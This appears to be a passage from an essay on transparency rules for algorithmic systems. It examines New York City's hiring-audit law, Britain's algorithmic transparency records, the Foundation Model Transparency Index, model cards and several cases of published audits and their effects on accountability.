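A longer search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), reported in *Auditing the Audits*, had similar results. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, from about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. They knew of no public list kept by the city. An employer that still uses a tool needs a new audit each year, but they could find only 13 successors from 2024 to the 25 reports from 2023. Some organisations had posted the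 new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results.

### Why hiding an audit can be cheaper

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, and at first it relied mainly on complaints. Job seekers who do not know that a tool scored them cannot complain about it. In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and had received few complaints (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

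The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, found another reason for the lack of complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches in the same set. In their December 2025 report, the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". The department agreed to most of their recommendations, which included wider reviews and a test of why people so rarely complain (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026).

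The penalty for one violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a federal discrimination case could cost an employer much more. Suppose an employer's tool has an impact ratio of 0.6. If the chance of a full year's fine is 2%, hiding the audit costs about $11,000 on average. If posting the audit adds five percentage points to the chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit, posting it costs $50,000 on average.

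Some employers seem to have reasoned this way. In a companion study, several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit the law required and then declined to post it. They also said that many, if not most, tools on the market have impact ratios below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were that low. One employer had removed its report before the study began, and an archived copy contained ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The researchers could not establish why it did so, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

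The figure Gerchick and colleagues report looks much worse, with 53% of their audits containing at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If each ratio independently has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios has about a 38% chance of containing at least one.

Other American states use different incentives. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have violated civil rights law if they use AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions, so a discriminatory result itself has legal consequences. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no bias audits. However, the state's courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to test.

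Enforcement in New York may also become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department that has a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a research division, and that counts algorithmic decisions among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Employers may do so before the department fines anyone, but job seekers cannot read lists that employers keep private.

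### British departments and a deadline

The British government has had more success in getting records published. In March 2024, a month after it announced that its transparency standard would become compulsory for central departments, only seven records existed. Computer Weekly reports that eight of 32 organisations in a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied with it. The number of records had risen to 59 by May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and to 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

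Announcing the rule was not enough to get records published. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who worked on the standard at the Government Digital Service, told the Open Government Partnership that teams did not submit their records immediately just because they had agreed to in a meeting, so the service planned how to help them. The government also promised that by the end of 2025 departments would publish a record for every tool covered by the rules that they had identified by March 2025, and it says they did. DWP's entry on benefit advances appeared about two weeks before the deadline.

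The 125 records cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate, because departments identified their own tools and the promise excluded the many public bodies attached to those departments. New York City's list of its algorithms has the same weakness, because the city relies on its agencies to report what they use (Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026)). A city spokesperson said that the latest list, from March 2026, contained a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting, wider use of AI, or both.

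A compulsory statement can also be almost useless. Australian government bodies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers reported that many were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

### Measuring completeness

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2023) introduced the most ambitious measure of openness for companies that build large AI models. The index gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Companies earn points for disclosing information, regardless of what it shows, so a developer that reports paying its data workers badly scores as well on that indicator as one that reports paying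 them well.

| Edition | Average score | Change in method |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | Researchers gathered public information on 10 developers |
| 2024 | 58 | 14 developers submitted reports |
| 2025 | 40 | New indicators, and new companies including DeepSeek and xAI |

Scores rose in 2024 partly because developers could supply information that the researchers had not found. On average, developers disclosed something new on about 17 indicators, and readers benefited because this information became public. But only 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers contacted took part, and the five that didn't may have been more secretive.

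*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) interprets the later fall in scores as a loss of openness. Part of the fall could come from a change in which companies were scored. For example, if the average for ten returning companies fell from 58 to 50 and three newcomers averaged 15, the overall average would be 42. Harder indicators could explain more of the fall. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare the same companies on indicators that appear in both editions.

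The detailed findings depend less on such comparisons. Companies usually published tests of their models' abilities and risks. They disclosed less about their methods, outsiders' role in the tests, and whether the training data contained the test questions, which can make a model look better than it is. The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, a public ranking would improve the worst records but produce few excellent ones. California's disclosure law for frontier developers took effect only after this edition.

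Smaller developers leave similar gaps. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Fewer than half of the models had a card, but those with one accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Readers would look for a model's faults in the last two.

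In New York's hiring audits, even the required facts were often missing. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool in 86% of audits, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Missing data can change a result completely. Suppose a tool advances half of all men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If *a* is the number of women known to have applied, *s* the number of them the tool advanced and *x* the number of applicants of unknown sex, the women's true selection rate lies between

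s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

if all the unknown applicants were women. That is between 45/150 and 95/150, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27.

On this assumption, the true ratio could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants were distributed like those whose details were known, the figure would be 28%, which is still too high for a reader to rely on a favorable audit.

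### Who reads the records?

The students' search gives some of the best evidence about ordinary readers, and it is discouraging. They had an hour of training and clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages per search, yet they often found nothing. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. Employers had scattered the audits among privacy notices, diversity statements and financial reports. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the published audits explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. Even a clear audit would not show how biased the employer's human recruiters are, which an applicant would need to know before asking for a human recruiter instead.

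*Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, BritainThinks' study for the British government of what citizens wanted, found that participants gave priority to information that people could find and understand, including people without an internet connection. But the Open Government Partnership reports that British research found the public may not actively look for such information. A sentence in a benefits office's letter would therefore reach more applicants than a perfect entry in a public register.

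The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* lists a March 2026 evaluation of how well British records increase public understanding and trust. It describes the method as an analysis of published records and gives no results. Such an analysis can establish whether the records are clear and complete, but finding out what people understand requires asking readers. An office could send the register entry to a random half of its flagged applicants and later ask both halves who made the decision and how to appeal.

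Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular Hugging Face models that had poor ones or none, and downloads then tended to increase. This suggests that developers notice documentation when they choose a model, but it does not show whether they read the warnings. The study did not include the people those models later affected.

### Software for reading the rules

Software might help when official documents are too long or technical for most people. Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Voyager* a public website they built with a library of 3,653 documents about AI from city, state and national governments. A resident can ask what a particular version of a bill requires and get an answer with links to the exact passages. The site can explain the same text from several viewpoints, such as a civilian's or a policymaker's, and users can draft amendments.

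To answer a question, the system searches for relevant passages, checks each statement in its draft answer against them, and searches again where support is missing. It removes statements that remain unsupported. On 360 test questions, it found an average of 83.0% of the necessary evidence among the first fifteen passages, compared with 80.5% for the best alternative. Without the checking step, it found 76.5%. The evidence it still misses matters in legal texts, because one missed exception can reverse a rule's meaning.

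In the user study, 24 people who knew little about two AI bills used the system to explore them. When asked what they would change, they mostly wanted to know how the provisions would work in practice, including what a bill covered and who would enforce it. These concerns were sensible, since unclear coverage and weak enforcement are what went wrong with Local Law 144.

The citations made answers seem well supported, but participants rarely opened the cited passages to check them. People who don't read public documents could therefore use a tool like this and rely on summaries they haven't checked. Gaikwad and colleagues tested the tool on bills. If it were used on records about particular systems, it would also be limited by what those records leave out. It could explain what DWP wrote about its model, but it could not supply the 17 fields that DWP withheld.

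### From a published fault to a correction

In August 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to estimate grades for students whose exams the government had cancelled because of COVID-19. On results day it published a technical report of more than 300 pages. The report showed that teachers' predictions counted for more in small classes, which were more common in private schools. Four days later the government abandoned the algorithm's grades in favour of teachers' predictions.

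The report helped critics explain what had gone wrong, but it was probably not the main cause of the reversal. Hundreds of thousands of students received their grades on the same morning, many protested, and a minister had to answer for the results. Applicants for housing support, by contrast, get their letters on different days and seldom meet. Ofqual's report came too late for anyone to correct the algorithm before students received their grades. *Designing transparency for government AI* argues that sharing information earlier could have reduced the harm in cases like this one.

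Companies have also improved their systems after outsiders published records about them. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for three companies' software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The rates were highest for darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test months later, the error rate for that group had fallen from 21% to 2% at Microsoft, from 35% to 17% at IBM and from 35% to 4% at Face++. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had rates of 31% and 23%. Without earlier figures for those two, the comparison suggests but does not prove that publicity caused the improvement. The three companies could also fix the fault without giving up the product.

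In other cases, critics needed information that the operator had not published. Journalists had to file a public records request to learn what Amsterdam's register entry on Slimme Check leaves out. San Diego ended the use of plate readers through its yearly review only after news of alleged misuse.

Secrecy can count against an operator in court. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to combine data from several agencies and look for welfare and tax fraud. The government had refused to reveal how the system calculated risk, and the court treated this lack of transparency as one reason the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. Campaigners won without a complete record because judges could demand a justification and act when it was inadequate.

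Most readers of published records have no means of testing a system themselves. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) points out that the EU AI Act does not give researchers and civil society access to data or models. The EU's law on large online platforms, by contrast, gives approved researchers some access. Someone who suspects a fault after reading an entry in the planned EU database would have to persuade a regulator to investigate, or sue.

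### Seeing a system and holding it to account

*Seeing without knowing*, a 2018 paper by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, explains why publication often disappoints. It criticises the assumption that people who can look inside a system will understand it, and that people who understand it can control it. Even the builders of a complex system may be unable to predict its behaviour from its code and data, and the system may change after outsiders have examined it. When readers do understand a fault, there may be nobody who has to answer them. If they then see the fault continue, they may become cynical.

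Ananny and Crawford also object that disclosure can shift the work of oversight onto individuals, who have to find the documents, interpret them and act on them. An operator can hide an important fact by releasing it among thousands of unimportant ones. They recommend examining the people, institutions and rules around the software as well as the software itself. For the benefits tool, that would mean asking how the score works, who set the threshold and who can cancel the contract.

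Evidence from New York strongly supports the view that publishing records is not enough to make operators answer for their systems. Supporters of the city's Local Law 144 expected job seekers to use published bias audits to avoid employers with biased hiring tools, but job seekers could hardly find the audits, and the regulator did little with those that existed. Employers supplied information without facing what Bovens calls a forum, a body that can question and judge them.

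Defenders of disclosure can reply that Ananny and Crawford concentrate on readers and overlook the people who write the records. An official who has to enter the number of wrongly flagged households must first have someone count them. The Government Digital Service says the British records have given it a full picture it would otherwise lack of how central government uses data and algorithms. Despite their criticisms, Wright and colleagues think Local Law 144 is most likely to work by making employers pause to measure their tools' results and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them that it uses automated tools elsewhere but has chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

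This argument supports asking operators to record measurements, but gives little reason to include fields they can fill with general statements. DWP, for example, answered a question about staff training with "N/A", which required no reflection. The evidence from New York is also weak because it comes mainly from what a few employers said about themselves. An employer that drops a tool may return the work to recruiters whose bias nobody measures. The prospect of publication makes officials careful only if somebody might check the entry, so even this effect depends on a few capable readers.

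### The costs of disclosure

Operators can treat a duty to publish as mere paperwork. Gerchick and colleagues found hiring audits that relied on artificial test data. In one, a computer had generated applicants' scores at random, and in another, every group had exactly the same selection rate. Neither audit shows how a tool treats real applicants. The city's rules make such audits possible. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let auditors decide how to gain access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

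A weak audit can be worse than none if it reassures people. One software supplier wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of bias, but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Selective disclosure also misleads readers, because a collection of mostly favourable audits suggests that hiring tools in general are fair. When auditors seldom publish their work, the public at least knows that it lacks information.

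Some of these problems come from the design of the duty and could easily be avoided. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any tool that scores or ranks job seekers, regardless of how employers say they use the scores, so that employers could no longer exempt themselves. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also want a single public collection of audits in a standard format. If employers had to add every new audit to it and leave the old ones in place, a missing or altered report would be easy to notice.

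Security is harder to reconcile with publication. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows British bodies to withhold details that could endanger people, obstruct law enforcement, harm someone's commercial interests or help others game a process. These reasons are legitimate, but the operator is usually the first to judge whether they apply, and it may also want to hide a fault. An independent body with access to the full record could check each refusal and publish its conclusion. This need not put the secret details at risk, since DWP has already shown classified material on its benefits model to the monitor of EU citizens' rights.
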